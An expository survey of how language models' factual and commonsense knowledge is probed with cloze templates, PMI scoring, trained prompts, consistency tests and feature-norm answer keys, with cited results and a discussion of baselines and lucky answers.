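PMI_DC = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral string) ]

The name stands for domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. The neutral string keeps the kind of task but leaves out the particular question. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral string is "because". An unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after both the full prompt and the neutral string, so its rarity largely cancels out.

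In a masked model, the tester can hide the subject instead. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) turns "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]" into "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and reads the predictions at the second gap, which gives the prompt-only distribution. For bananas, the template becomes "Most [MASK] are [MASK]." In the invented example, the word "bananas" makes "green" 5 times as probable and "yellow" 12.5 times as probable. The corrected scores are 1.6 for "green" and 2.5 for "yellow", so "yellow" ranks first.

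The correction can help a great deal or do harm. Holtzman and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without worked examples:

| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI_DC | Question hidden | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 | 20 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 | 25 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 | 25 |
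| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 | 25 |

With this model, the correction was best or tied for best on ten of the 16 test sets. On HellaSwag it did much worse than averaging, probably because many of the wrong endings are odd in themselves and the correction discounts that oddness.

Holtzman and colleagues believe the correction helps because it removes surface form competition, and they tested this with COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. They reversed the questions, so the model scored "the bar closed" after each of two possible reasons instead of scoring the reasons themselves. Both options then have the same text to predict, so synonyms can't compete. If competition was making raw probabilities less accurate, accuracy should rise. It rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. These results leave it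 unclear why the correction works, though reversing a sentence can also make it less natural, which might hide a gain.

The formula is also biased against answers that fit many questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that such answers have a high probability after the neutral string, so the correction lowers their scores even where they are right. Suppose the prompt-only probabilities are the same as before and the model completes "Most limes are" with "green" at 0.05 and "yellow" at 0.02. Ranking by raw probability gives the right answer, green, but the corrected ratios are 4.2 for green and 5.0 for yellow, so the correction changes the answer to yellow.

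Rare words cause the opposite problem. If "purple" had a probability of 0.0001 with the subject hidden and 0.002 after "bananas", its ratio would be 20 and it would rank above "yellow". A tiny error in the denominator changes the ratio more when the denominator is small.

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options. It generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models they tested, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003. They recommend it for models without instruction tuning when the prompt leaves out the options, and advise against it for instruction-tuned models.

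Current work has not settled on one version. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) mixes corrected and raw scores and adds a term for length:

score = (1 − λ) PMI + λ log P(answer | context) + α × length

It picks λ and α separately for each language and task, using questions with known answers. That may raise accuracy, but the score then reflects some fitting to the test as well as what the model learned from text. *Consistency Without Alignment* had to abandon a neutral prompt without options because the answers' probabilities changed with the number of options shown. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) applies no such correction. It tries to limit competition by keeping spacing and format consistent.

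*PromptNCE* (2026) instead asks the model to pick the true answer from a list that also contains distractors. If the distractors are drawn in proportion to how common they are overall, an ideal guesser picks each answer with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios on the list. If the list is green, yellow and brown, the probability for yellow is 12.5/20, or 62.5%. Adding a fourth colour would lower this figure but leave the order of the first three unchanged.

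### A short list of the right type

To complete "Paris is the capital of ___", a model has to work out that the answer is a country, and then which country it is. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) calls these tasks typing and ranking. It removes the typing task by allowing only answers that occur with the relation in LAMA's T-REx facts, an average of 151 per relation.

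Dufter and colleagues then compared BERT-base with fastText, an older method that represents each word by a static vector, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. To answer a question, they compared the subject's vector with each candidate's and picked the most similar candidate. The list of candidates was the only information this method had about the relation.

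| Method | Vocabulary size | P@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 22.0 |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6 |
| fastText, BERT's vocabulary | 30,000 | 26.9 |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3 |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2 |

So fastText, which never reads the sentence, did slightly better than BERT, but only with a far larger vocabulary. With BERT's own vocabulary, fastText has to average the vectors of word pieces, and it scored much lower. BERT is better at building the meaning of a name from its parts. It can also guess what type of answer a sentence needs, though the experiment gave both methods that information.

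An accuracy of 40% on a short list of allowed answers does not show that the model used the relation at all. Dante, for example, was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. If the questions about his birthplace and place of death have the same list of allowed answers, and it includes both cities, fastText must give the same answer to both questions because the subject's vector is the same. It gets at most one of them right, but it can still do well on a test that rarely includes two such questions about the same person.

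Equal scores also don't prove that BERT works by similarity too. Dufter and colleagues raise that possibility, and *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues estimated that the predictions of 32 models depend partly on how often a subject and an object occur together in the training text. Retraining the models on altered text would have been too expensive, so the estimate relies on a diagram of causes and effects they drew up themselves.

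Colour probes are especially easy for static vectors because the list has only eleven words, all of them colours. A static vector for "banana" gives the right answer if it is closer to "yellow" than to the other ten words. A model's colour score is more informative if the tester reports the static-vector score next to it.

### Senses instead of words

Words are awkward answers because one word can have several meanings. Loureiro and Jorge (2022) give the example of "mouse" in *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT-large completed "A mouse is made of [MASK]" with "wood", "clay" and "bone", and nobody can tell which kind of mouse those answers describe.

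They extended BERT's vocabulary with 117,659 senses from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For each sense, they averaged BERT's internal states over example sentences and combined the result with a representation of the dictionary definition. A linear mapping then converted this into the form BERT uses for its own tokens. This required no further training of BERT. With the animal sense of "mouse" in the prompt, the top answers were "round bone", "bone" and "leg". With the computer device, they were "fluorocarbon plastic", "glass" and "wire glass". With the sense meaning a timid person, they were three kinds of wood.

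The full version of SenseLAMA has 52,000 questions, with all the senses as candidates, and P@1 was 7.2%. A core version has 2,925 questions about frequent senses, with 4,960 candidates. P@1 on the core version was 24.4%, and the right sense was in the top ten for 59.1% of questions. The full version's score is lower partly because its list of candidates is longer, but its questions also cover rarer things.

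For these scores, Loureiro and Jorge also put the dictionary definition of the subject before each question. Without the definition, P@1 on the core version fell to 16.9%. Definitions may mention the answer or something close to it, so the higher score partly measures how well BERT extracts information from the prompt.

Listing word senses solves the spelling problem, since "grey" and "gray" can share an entry, but it also introduces new competing answers. "Wood", "redwood" and "yellowwood" are separate candidates, and in one example two senses of the verb "move" ranked first and second.

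Loureiro and Jorge also repeated the comparison with static vectors, using their sense vectors without the definitions. On the core questions from WordNet, such as what kind of thing something is, picking the closest vector gave a P@1 of 26.1%, against 21.2% for templates. On the questions from ConceptNet, which are closest to common sense, it scored 3.1%, against 10.2% for templates, so the sentence clearly matters there. But the candidates came from every type, so this method also had to find the right type of answer, which Dufter and colleagues had fixed in advance. The gap could be smaller on a list already restricted to materials or colours.

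### What a score has to beat

The chance baseline is simple to calculate, since a random guess among *k* candidates with one right answer is correct 1/*k* of the time. It is also the easiest baseline to beat, because in real answer keys some answers are correct more often than others.

A majority baseline, such as LAMA's frequency baseline, always gives the most common answer in the answer key, and for some relations it is hard to beat. Wiland and colleagues found that Antarctica is the answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, because Wikidata lists so many small islands there. Similarly, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, always giving the more common answer scores 62.2%, while the largest GPT-3 scored 62.5% in tests by Holtzman and colleagues.

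Cao and colleagues built a test that, like BEAR, makes every answer equally common. It covers the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx facts, and BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4 on LAMA to 16.5. They take this drop as evidence that the original score came largely from a lucky match between the prompts and the answer key. But the majority baseline fell further, from 22.0 to 1.7, so BERT-large's lead over it grew from about 8 points to 15. BERT-large's predictions are better evidence of guessing. On the balanced test, the five most common right answers for a relation covered 8% of questions on average, while the model's five most common predictions covered 52%.

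Dufter and colleagues checked for the same effect by removing the questions with the most common answer. BERT-base's score fell from 39.6 to 35.7, and fastText's rose from 41.2 to 42.5.

A majority baseline always gives the most common answer in the key, but a model may rate other answers as likely whatever the question. A frequency baseline here ranks the candidates by how common they are in text, or by the model's predictions with the subject or question hidden. In the banana example, it answers "green" for every object. The "question hidden" column in the GPT-3 table above is a baseline of this kind. On ARC Easy it scores 36.2%, well above chance, so some right answers there are just likelier phrases. On OpenBookQA it scores 10.6%, well below chance, so the likelier phrases are usually wrong, and a raw score of 33.2% understates how much the model gets from the question.

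## The wording of the template

Petroni and colleagues called their LAMA scores a lower bound because other templates did better for some relations. By this argument, the model stores at least as many facts as the score indicates, and a better template might retrieve more.

They supported this by comparing a badly worded template to a wrong relation name in a query to a traditional knowledge base, which stores each relation under a single name. If the name is "works-For" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the accuracy is 0, although the knowledge base contains all the facts.

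A database returns nothing when the name in a query is wrong, but a language model always returns a word, which may be right by luck. The wording of a template can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

### Searching for better templates

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound by finding better templates automatically. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words between them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[X] was born in [Y]". In "The capital of France is Paris", the important words come before the subject, so they used grammatical analysis to extract "capital of [X] is [Y]". They also translated existing templates into German and back, which can turn "[X] shares a border with [Y]" into "[X] adjoins [Y]".

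This gave them up to 40 templates per relation from each method. They measured each template's accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata facts, then either used the best one or combined them all with learned weights:

score(a) = Σ_i w_i log p(a | subject, template i)

The weights w_i add up to one. Because the formula averages logarithms, an answer's score drops sharply if its probability is very low under any template with a large weight.

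| P@1 on LAMA's T-REx facts | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own templates | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| At least one template right | 52.6 | 56.1 |

The last row is not a usable method, since only someone with the answer key can tell which template to trust.

Jiang and colleagues also reported a stricter average in which every distinct answer within a relation has equal weight. Always giving the most common answer then scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%. BERT-base scored 22.8% with both LAMA's templates and the best single templates, so the three-point gain in the table came from common answers. The weighted combination still raised the score to 26.6%, and BERT-large gained even from single templates.

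Some of the new templates fix faults in the old ones. The largest gain Jiang and colleagues list, 60 percentage points, came from replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]". Adolphs and colleagues explain that the old template did worse because it calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic", while the answer key has nouns, such as "Islam". Changing "plays in [Y] position" to "plays at [Y] position" gained 23 points.

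Other templates score well but no longer express the relation. Cao and colleagues found that, for the place where a person worked, BERT-large scored 11.0% with "[X] used to work in [Y]" and 40.3% with "[X] was born in [Y]". A right answer to the second template is poor evidence that BERT knows where a person worked, even though many people work where they were born.

### Prompts trained on other facts

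Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up on ordinary English and let an algorithm choose the words. The algorithm places several "trigger" tokens between the subject and the gap, all of them mask symbols at first. It then replaces the triggers one at a time. For each token *w* in the vocabulary, it estimates how much swapping in *w* would raise the log-probability of the right answers. Apart from a constant that is the same for every *w*, the estimate is

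gain(w) ≈ e(w) · ∇ log p(right answer | prompt)

Here e(w) is the list of numbers that represents *w* at the model's input, and ∇ is the gradient, which measures how small changes to the current trigger's numbers would affect the log-probability. The algorithm then runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best one.

With seven triggers per relation, BERT-base scored 43.3%. The prompts are hard to read. One prompt for the position a sportsperson plays is "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]". Shin and colleagues did not allow proper nouns or answers from the training facts as triggers, so that the algorithm could not write a common answer into the prompt.

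Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that triggers be tokens at all. In their method, OptiPrompt, each trigger is a list of 768 numbers that training can set freely. The training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(right answer | subject, triggers)

over N training facts, about 800 per relation, and leaves all of BERT's own parameters unchanged. The best version, which starts from the words of LAMA's templates, scored 48.6% with BERT-base.

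Both methods adjust the prompt using right answers to other questions about the same relation, so the score of 48.6% may not be a lower bound on the share of these facts that BERT-base stores. The adjustment would be harmless if facts about some people revealed nothing about others. For example, knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues found that the training facts do help. They fitted two simple programs to these facts, neither containing a language model. The first always gives the most common training answer, and it scored 17.3% on LAMA. The second, a naive Bayes classifier, also counts which answers go with which words in the subject's name, and it scored 24.6%. It got 62.0% of manufacturers right, since names like "BMW M Coupe" contain the answer. It also seems to have learned to associate the word "football"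 in a name with membership in FIFA.

They then trained OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. This network had not been pretrained on any text, so its correct answers could only come from the training facts. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, it scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% for the real BERT-base. Nearly all its correct answers were the most common training answer. On the questions about continents, it scored 72.3% because the answer to so many of them is Antarctica.

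AutoPrompt gave no correct answers with the random network, but its prompts still exploit common answers with the real BERT. For six relations, they produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. With the prompt "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated", BERT-base answered "bishop" for every person in LAMA's questions about positions held. Shin and colleagues had already noted that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

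The random network scored 19.9 points and BERT scored 50.8, so at least 30.9 of BERT's points must come from facts that the random network missed. Some of those could still be guesses, since a trained network can make more use of clues such as the nationality of a name. BERT may also have stored some of the facts that the random network guessed correctly, so its score could include more or fewer than 19.9 points from guessing.

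Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if the naive Bayes classifier predicts it, or if either of two partly or fully randomised versions of BERT does after training on the other facts. The table gives BERT-base's P@1, with AutoPrompt using five triggers.

| Prompts | Easy | Hard | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own templates | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Best single template from Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
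| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats LAMA's templates by 27 points on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones, so most of the apparent gain in knowledge was on facts that a program could have guessed. OptiPrompt beats the templates by 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. The 9-point lead is better evidence that LAMA's templates missed some knowledge, although Zhong and colleagues caution that the hard facts may follow patterns that their three programs did not find.

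### How far the template decides the answer

Templates written by people can also favour particular answers. Cao and colleagues studied how much of BERT-large's behaviour comes from the template, whatever subject is filled in.

They used WIKI-UNI, the balanced test on which BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4 to 16.5. To build it, they sampled 50,000 facts from Wikidata for each LAMA relation and found the median number of facts per answer. They removed facts from the more common answers until each had the median number, and dropped the rarer answers entirely, which left about 70,000 facts.

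BERT-large's answers had much the same distribution on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA. If it had recalled the facts, its answers on WIKI-UNI would have been spread evenly. The correlation between the two distributions was above 0.8 for more than half of the relations, and this held for LAMA's own templates, the mined ones and AutoPrompt's.

They then hid the subjects to get the prompt-only distribution. It correlated above 0.6 with the model's answers on WIKI-UNI, again for more than half of the relations. Cao and colleagues concluded that the model is doing "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines which answers are likely and the subject only moderately influences the choice among them.

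"Guessing" is too strong if it suggests that the subject hardly matters. On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large scored about ten times the 1.7% baseline, which is the highest average score possible without using the subject. Two sets of answers can have similar totals for each answer but match the answers to subjects very differently. The subject's name clearly helps, but this result doesn't show whether the model uses a stored fact or a clue in the name.

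Cao and colleagues also compared the prompt-only distribution with the distribution of right answers in LAMA. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

| Prompts | P@1 on LAMA | Divergence from the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own templates | 30.4 | 12.3 |
| Mined templates | 39.5 | 10.4 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.4 | 10.3 |

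Prompts with higher scores have prompt-only distributions closer to the answer key. Cao and colleagues take this to mean that searches for better prompts have been fitting the test's common answers rather than improving recall. For places of work, for example, the "was born in" template has a divergence of 2.2, compared with 19.1 for the template that mentions work.

But the divergence can also fall because a template calls for the right kind of word. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[X] is [Y] citizen", which fits "Norwegian" better than "Norway", the form in the answer key. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT-base's answer was "Danish". With "[X] returned to [Y]", BERT-large's accuracy on citizenship rose from 0 to 43.6%, and the divergence fell from 24.7 to 6.3. Some of this improvement probably comes from favouring common countries, but some must come from calling for a country's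 name, and the divergence combines the two effects.

Putting worked examples before the question can clarify what kind of answer is expected. Adolphs and colleagues found that BERT-large completed "Rodmarton is a" with "farmer", although Rodmarton is an English village. When the prompt began with "M.S.I. Airport is a airport", the top two answers were "town" and "village", so an example about an airport was enough to indicate that the subject was a place. When the prompt began with "Nantmor is a village", BERT-large gave "village" a probability of 75.5%, but that prompt already contained the right answer. Ten examples with similar subjects raised BERT-large's P@1 on T-REx to 44.8, and some of that gain may come from copying.

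Cao and colleagues excluded examples that contained the right answer, and P@1 still rose from 30.4 to 36.2. They then ranked the right answer only among words of the same type, such as cities among cities. Its rank improved for 33% of the questions, stayed the same for 35% and got worse for 31%. The examples made the required type of answer clearer but hardly helped BERT-large choose within that type.

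### One fact in several wordings

If a model has stored a fact, harmless changes of wording should not change its answer. In an early test, Petroni and colleagues took up to 100 facts per relation and masked the answer in ten different Wikipedia sentences for each fact. The rank of the right answer varied least for the two versions of BERT and the ELMo model trained on 5.5 billion words. These models had also trained on the most Wikipedia text, so they may simply have seen those sentences before.

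*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more careful test called ParaRel. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, such as "[X] originally aired on [Y]" and "[X] premiered on [Y]". Experts wrote or checked every template. Graduate students who judged a sample accepted 95.5% as paraphrases, so bad templates can explain only a small part of any inconsistency.

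Consistency is the percentage of pairs of templates for the same fact for which the model gives the same top answer, right or wrong. Elazar and colleagues measured it on the 31 relations in which each subject has one right answer, and let the model choose only from answers that occur with the relation. This makes the scores higher than on the original LAMA.

| | Right with LAMA's template | Pairs that agree | Right with every template | Right with at least one |
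|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1 | 100 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |

A tester could therefore report that BERT-large knows 29.5%, 48.1% or 65.7% of the facts, depending on how many templates must produce the correct answer. Elazar and colleagues took the highest figure as a sign that these models lack much of the information in T-REx, since many wordings failed to retrieve it.

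Luck can also inflate the highest figure the most. ParaRel averages between eight and nine templates per relation. A model that guessed independently on each of nine templates, with a 5% chance of being right each time, would be right at least once for 37% of facts (1 − 0.95⁹). A model's answers to paraphrases are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but it grows with each added template.

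Requiring a model to answer correctly with every template removes scattered lucky answers. It doesn't remove the correct answers of a model that always gives the same popular answer, because that answer doesn't change with the template. BERT-large leads such a model by 25 points with LAMA's template but by only 6 when every template has to work, and RoBERTa-large falls just below it under the strict measure. The strict measure can also understate what a model knows, because a model fails a fact if it gets even one awkward template wrong.

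Later work still uses both kinds of measure. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) introduced MyriadLAMA, a dataset with many different prompts for each fact. The paper reports that models hold more knowledge than even the best template reveals, and that tuning models to follow instructions made them worse at recalling facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has *encoded* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, for example when the prompt is the source text cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and when given the object and asked for the subject. With these definitions, researchers don't have to agree on the right template, but a model that never stored the fact may still guess it if a long passage of source text narrows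 down the answer.

### Choosing a colour prompt with the answers in hand

The colour tests include an extreme case of choosing templates by their results. Liu and colleagues compared models on CoDa, a set of 521 objects for which people judged the typical colours. For RoBERTa-large, they cite an accuracy of 37.6% from Paik and colleagues, which they say is based on the best of ten hand-written templates for each object. When Liu and colleagues used one fixed template for every object, "It is known that most [X] have the color", RoBERTa-large scored 7.3%. Choosing at random among the eleven colours would score 9.1%.

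Nobody can pick the best template for bananas without already knowing that bananas are yellow. The choice therefore passes information from the answer key to the score. A model that guessed independently with each of ten templates would have at least one hit for

1 − (10/11)¹⁰ = 61%

of objects. Five such guesses would already give 38%, about what RoBERTa-large scored. Its answers to the ten templates were surely not independent, so this doesn't prove that it was guessing. But 9.1% is the wrong baseline for a best-of-ten score, and 37.6% is no lower bound on the colours RoBERTa-large knows.

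The 7.3% isn't a good estimate either. With the same fixed template, RoBERTa-large's ranking of the colours had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with people's judgements and 0.56 with how often each colour word precedes the object's name in Google's collection of books. Its ranking contained information about colours even though its first choice was usually wrong. It would be fairer to choose one template using some of the objects and test it on the rest. With the ten templates from Paik and colleagues, that template's score could not exceed the best-of-ten score for the same objects.

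Liu and colleagues also varied the wording for the largest GPT-3, without worked examples. Here each template applies to all the objects.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It is known that **most** [X] have the color | 55.5 |
| It is known that **all** [X] have the color | 49.9 |
| It is known that [X] have the color | 46.3 |
| It is known that **some** [X] have the color | 27.3 |
| It is known that **few** [X] have the color | 22.5 |
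| It is known that **no** [X] have the color | 14.0 |
| It is common sense that the color of most [X] are | 62.2 |
| It is known that color of most [X] are | 56.6 |
| It is commonly known that most [X] have the color | 53.0 |
| Common sense most [X] color | 43.4 |

The answer key has the typical colour in every case, so the drop in score from "most" to "no" is mostly a success. "Yellow" is a better completion for "most bananas have the color" than for "few bananas have the color", but a model that only matched object names with colour words would give the same answer to both. The low score for "some" fits this explanation too. Some bananas are yellow, but people who write "some" usually mean that others are different.

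The odd wording of "no bananas have the color" seems unlikely to explain the fall to 14.0% on its own, because GPT-3 still scored 43.4% with the last prompt in the table, which is ungrammatical. Accuracy measures only how often GPT-3 chose the typical colour, not whether its other choices were sensible. GPT-3 also seems to understand "no" only partly, since it still chose the typical colour more often than random guessing would.

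Wording matters much less among the paraphrases that keep "most". Liu and colleagues estimate that a grammatical paraphrase raises or lowers the score by up to about 6 points. They picked their main template arbitrarily and kept it for the main comparison, even though another scored 62.2%. The selection that inflates the 37.6% therefore doesn't affect the 55.5%, which is still much higher.

### When a score is still a lower bound

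The lower-bound argument can be repaired by separating two sources of right answers. For a template *t*, let recalled(t) be the share of facts the model gets right because it has stored them, and lucky(t) the share it gets right for any other reason. Then

P@1(t) = recalled(t) + lucky(t)

The model can't recall more than it has stored, so

stored ≥ P@1(t) − lucky(t)

Petroni and colleagues' argument covers only the case where lucky(t) is zero. When it is not zero, the tester has to estimate it, and its value can change with the template.

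Adding a single word to a template can change a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues' paraphrases include "[X] has the position of a [Y]", which adds only "a" to LAMA's template. Zhong and colleagues report that this doubled BERT-base's accuracy on the relation, from 8.0% to 16.1%. It also made BERT-base answer "bishop" for 50.9% of the people, up from 9.5%, although only 27.3% of them were bishops. The extra "a" may have helped BERT-base recall some positions. But a model that answered "bishop" every time would score 27.3%, so the higher accuracy does not raise the lower bound on what BERT-base knows.

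The original argument works well for capitals. On the two relations that link countries or regions with their capitals, always giving the most common training answer scored 0.2% and the naive Bayes classifier scored 0.3%, so these kinds of luck are negligible. BERT-base scored 68.0% with LAMA's hand-written templates. The trained prompts did worse, with 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 59.6% for the best overall version of OptiPrompt. There were few common answers to learn in training, because knowing one capital is almost no help in predicting another.

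When a relation has a few dominant answers, a template can score well by favouring them, even if the tester chose it on separate facts. Jiang and colleagues kept their training facts apart from LAMA's, as did Shin and colleagues, but the training facts and LAMA's both came from Wikidata and had many of the same common answers. Shin and colleagues suggest rebalancing the training facts. If the test facts are balanced as well, favouring "bishop" or "Antarctica" gives a template no advantage, either when the tester chooses it or when the tester scores it.

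## Where the correct answers come from

The answer key for "The capital of France is ___" needs only one word, but the key for "Birds have ___" needs several, because "wings", "beaks", "feathers" and "hearts" all fit equally well. Commonsense generalisations also have exceptions. People accept "birds can fly" even though penguins can't. Some properties are also more typical than others. Ripe strawberries are nearly always red, while apples are often red but may be green or yellow.

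Testers have to decide which words count as correct. They usually take these answers from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between concepts; feature norms, which record the properties people list for a concept; and crowd ratings, in which people judge statements with the blank filled in.

### Collected sentences

LAMA's questions from the knowledge graph ConceptNet are everyday statements that people contributed to a collection called Open Mind Common Sense. If several statements expressed the same fact, Petroni and colleagues picked one at random. The contributor who wrote that birds have feathers was stating a fact about birds, not choosing the best way to complete "Birds have ___", so BERT-large's answer, "wings", is marked wrong even though it is also true. For "Time is ___", the only answer marked correct is "finite", which is debatable, so BERT-large gets no credit for "passing"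 or "precious", both ordinary things to say about time.

Other misses are real mistakes. For example, BERT-large ranked "cry" and "die" above "laugh" as things a joke would make you want to do. Both this error and "wings" count equally as misses under P@1.

Some ConceptNet items are faulty. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, looked through ConceptNet's 3,894 pairs of a concept and a property and found entries such as "divine forgive" and "ten 10". One LAMA question is about what one must know about bananas to understand an event in which a monkey eats them. The answer marked correct is "yellow", although "edible" would be more useful.

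Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Birds have four legs?!*, built a cleaner test, NumerSense, from the same collection. They took sentences containing one of twelve number words and corrected them by hand. Graduate students then vetted the sentences in two rounds, leaving 1,131 that every annotator accepted, such as "Ants have six legs" and "A cube has six faces". The model ranks only number words, which mostly removes the problem of rival answers, because usually only one number is correct.

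Lin and colleagues then added versions with an extra adjective, such as "round" before "wheels", for a total of 3,145 test items. They used another 10,492 sentences from a different collection for training, bringing the whole set to about 13,600.

| Accuracy, % | Original sentences | Including added adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 37.63 | 27.18 |
| RoBERTa-large | 45.85 | 35.66 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on number sentences | 54.06 | 47.52 |
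| People, no outside information | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| People, Wikipedia allowed | 96.3 | 93.7 |

Lin and colleagues compare the best model's 54.06% with the 96.3% that people scored with Wikipedia. The 89.7% that people scored without it is a fairer comparison, because the model couldn't look anything up either. Both human figures are based on the majority answer of three people on each of 300 sampled items. Without Wikipedia, people still disagreed with the key on about one item in ten, so some of these facts are not widely known, or the key is open to dispute. Whether "The world contains seven continents" is correct, for example, depends on which convention a person learned at school. The model scores date from 2020 and are weak evidence about current models.

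Even if every answer in the key is correct, a model can score well by favoring the same answer whatever the question. When Lin and colleagues put each of 1,000 random words into the blank in "a ___ usually has [MASK] legs", BERT-large gave "four" an average probability of 39.3% and "two" 18.3%. It would do well on a list of mostly four-legged animals without knowing anything about them.

### What people list and what is true

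Psychologists collect feature norms by showing people a word and asking for its properties. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) reports norms collected online from 123 speakers of British English. Thirty people saw each concept, out of 638 in total, and each person gave at least five properties for it. They began each property by choosing "is", "has", "does", "made of" or an open option from a menu. The researchers merged different wordings of the same property, such as "made of cloth" and "made of fabric", and kept every property that at least two people had produced. The number of people who list a property is its production frequency.

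People tend to list the properties that set a concept apart, so production frequency does not measure how true a property is. In a sample of the partly processed answers for "turtle", 23 of the 30 people mentioned the shell, four the tail and only two the head, both of whom called it small. All turtles have heads, but so do most animals. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, give the example that people prefer "goes moo" to "has a heart". People would hardly ever describe a dog as larger than a pencil, although anyone could confirm that it is.

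*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much the lists leave out. People usually list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and for little else. When asked directly, most agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello. There were about 6.4 million pairs of object and property, far too many for human judges, so the researchers had one language model, Flan-T5, judge each pair and another, GPT-4o, check the pairs Flan-T5 accepted. The average number of properties per object rose from about 20 to about 700.

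Some of the additions must be false, though the method agreed closely with people on 6,122 pairs where the human judges had been unanimous. If 700 is roughly right, the listed properties are about 3% of the true ones in the pool, so a model that completed sentences with randomly chosen true properties would nearly always be marked wrong. The longer lists would make a fairer answer key, but language models filled them in, so they would be a poor independent test of language models.

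The lists also vary with the procedure. Devereux and colleagues compared their norms with an older set for the 415 concepts that both covered, counting only properties that at least five people had produced. The number of properties per concept correlated at just 0.35 between the two sets. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, describe a set that used pictures instead of words. One picture showed a basket overflowing with toys, and people mostly described the toys. They also note that the minimum number of people required to keep a property is two, three or five, depending on the norms, so a completion can be right under one set and wrong under another.

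### Cloze tests built from the lists

Weir and colleagues used the CSLB norms in a way that avoids much of this trouble. They gave the model the properties and masked the concept, as in "A ___ has fur, is big, and has claws." For each of 266 concepts, they started with the property that most people had listed and added more, up to ten, which made 2,660 prompts. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank:

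MRR = (1/N) Σ_i 1/rank_i

where rank_i is the position of the right concept in the model's list for prompt *i*. A concept in first place earns 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1.

RoBERTa-large scored 0.23 when the prompt gave one property. With ten, the four tested models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85. Many animals have fur, but far fewer are also big and brown and live in woods, so each added property leaves fewer defensible answers. Sometimes even ten properties don't narrow the answers to one. The ten for "buffalo" fit a cow just as well, and RoBERTa-large's first answer was "cow".

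They also asked for the properties directly, with the prompt "Everyone knows that a bear has ___". The table shows the most common human answers, how many people gave each one, and RoBERTa-large's top five answers.

| People | | RoBERTa-large | |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 27 | teeth | 0.36 |
| claws | 15 | claws | 0.18 |
| teeth | 11 | eyes | 0.05 |
| cubs | 7 | ears | 0.03 |
| paws | 7 | horns | 0.02 |

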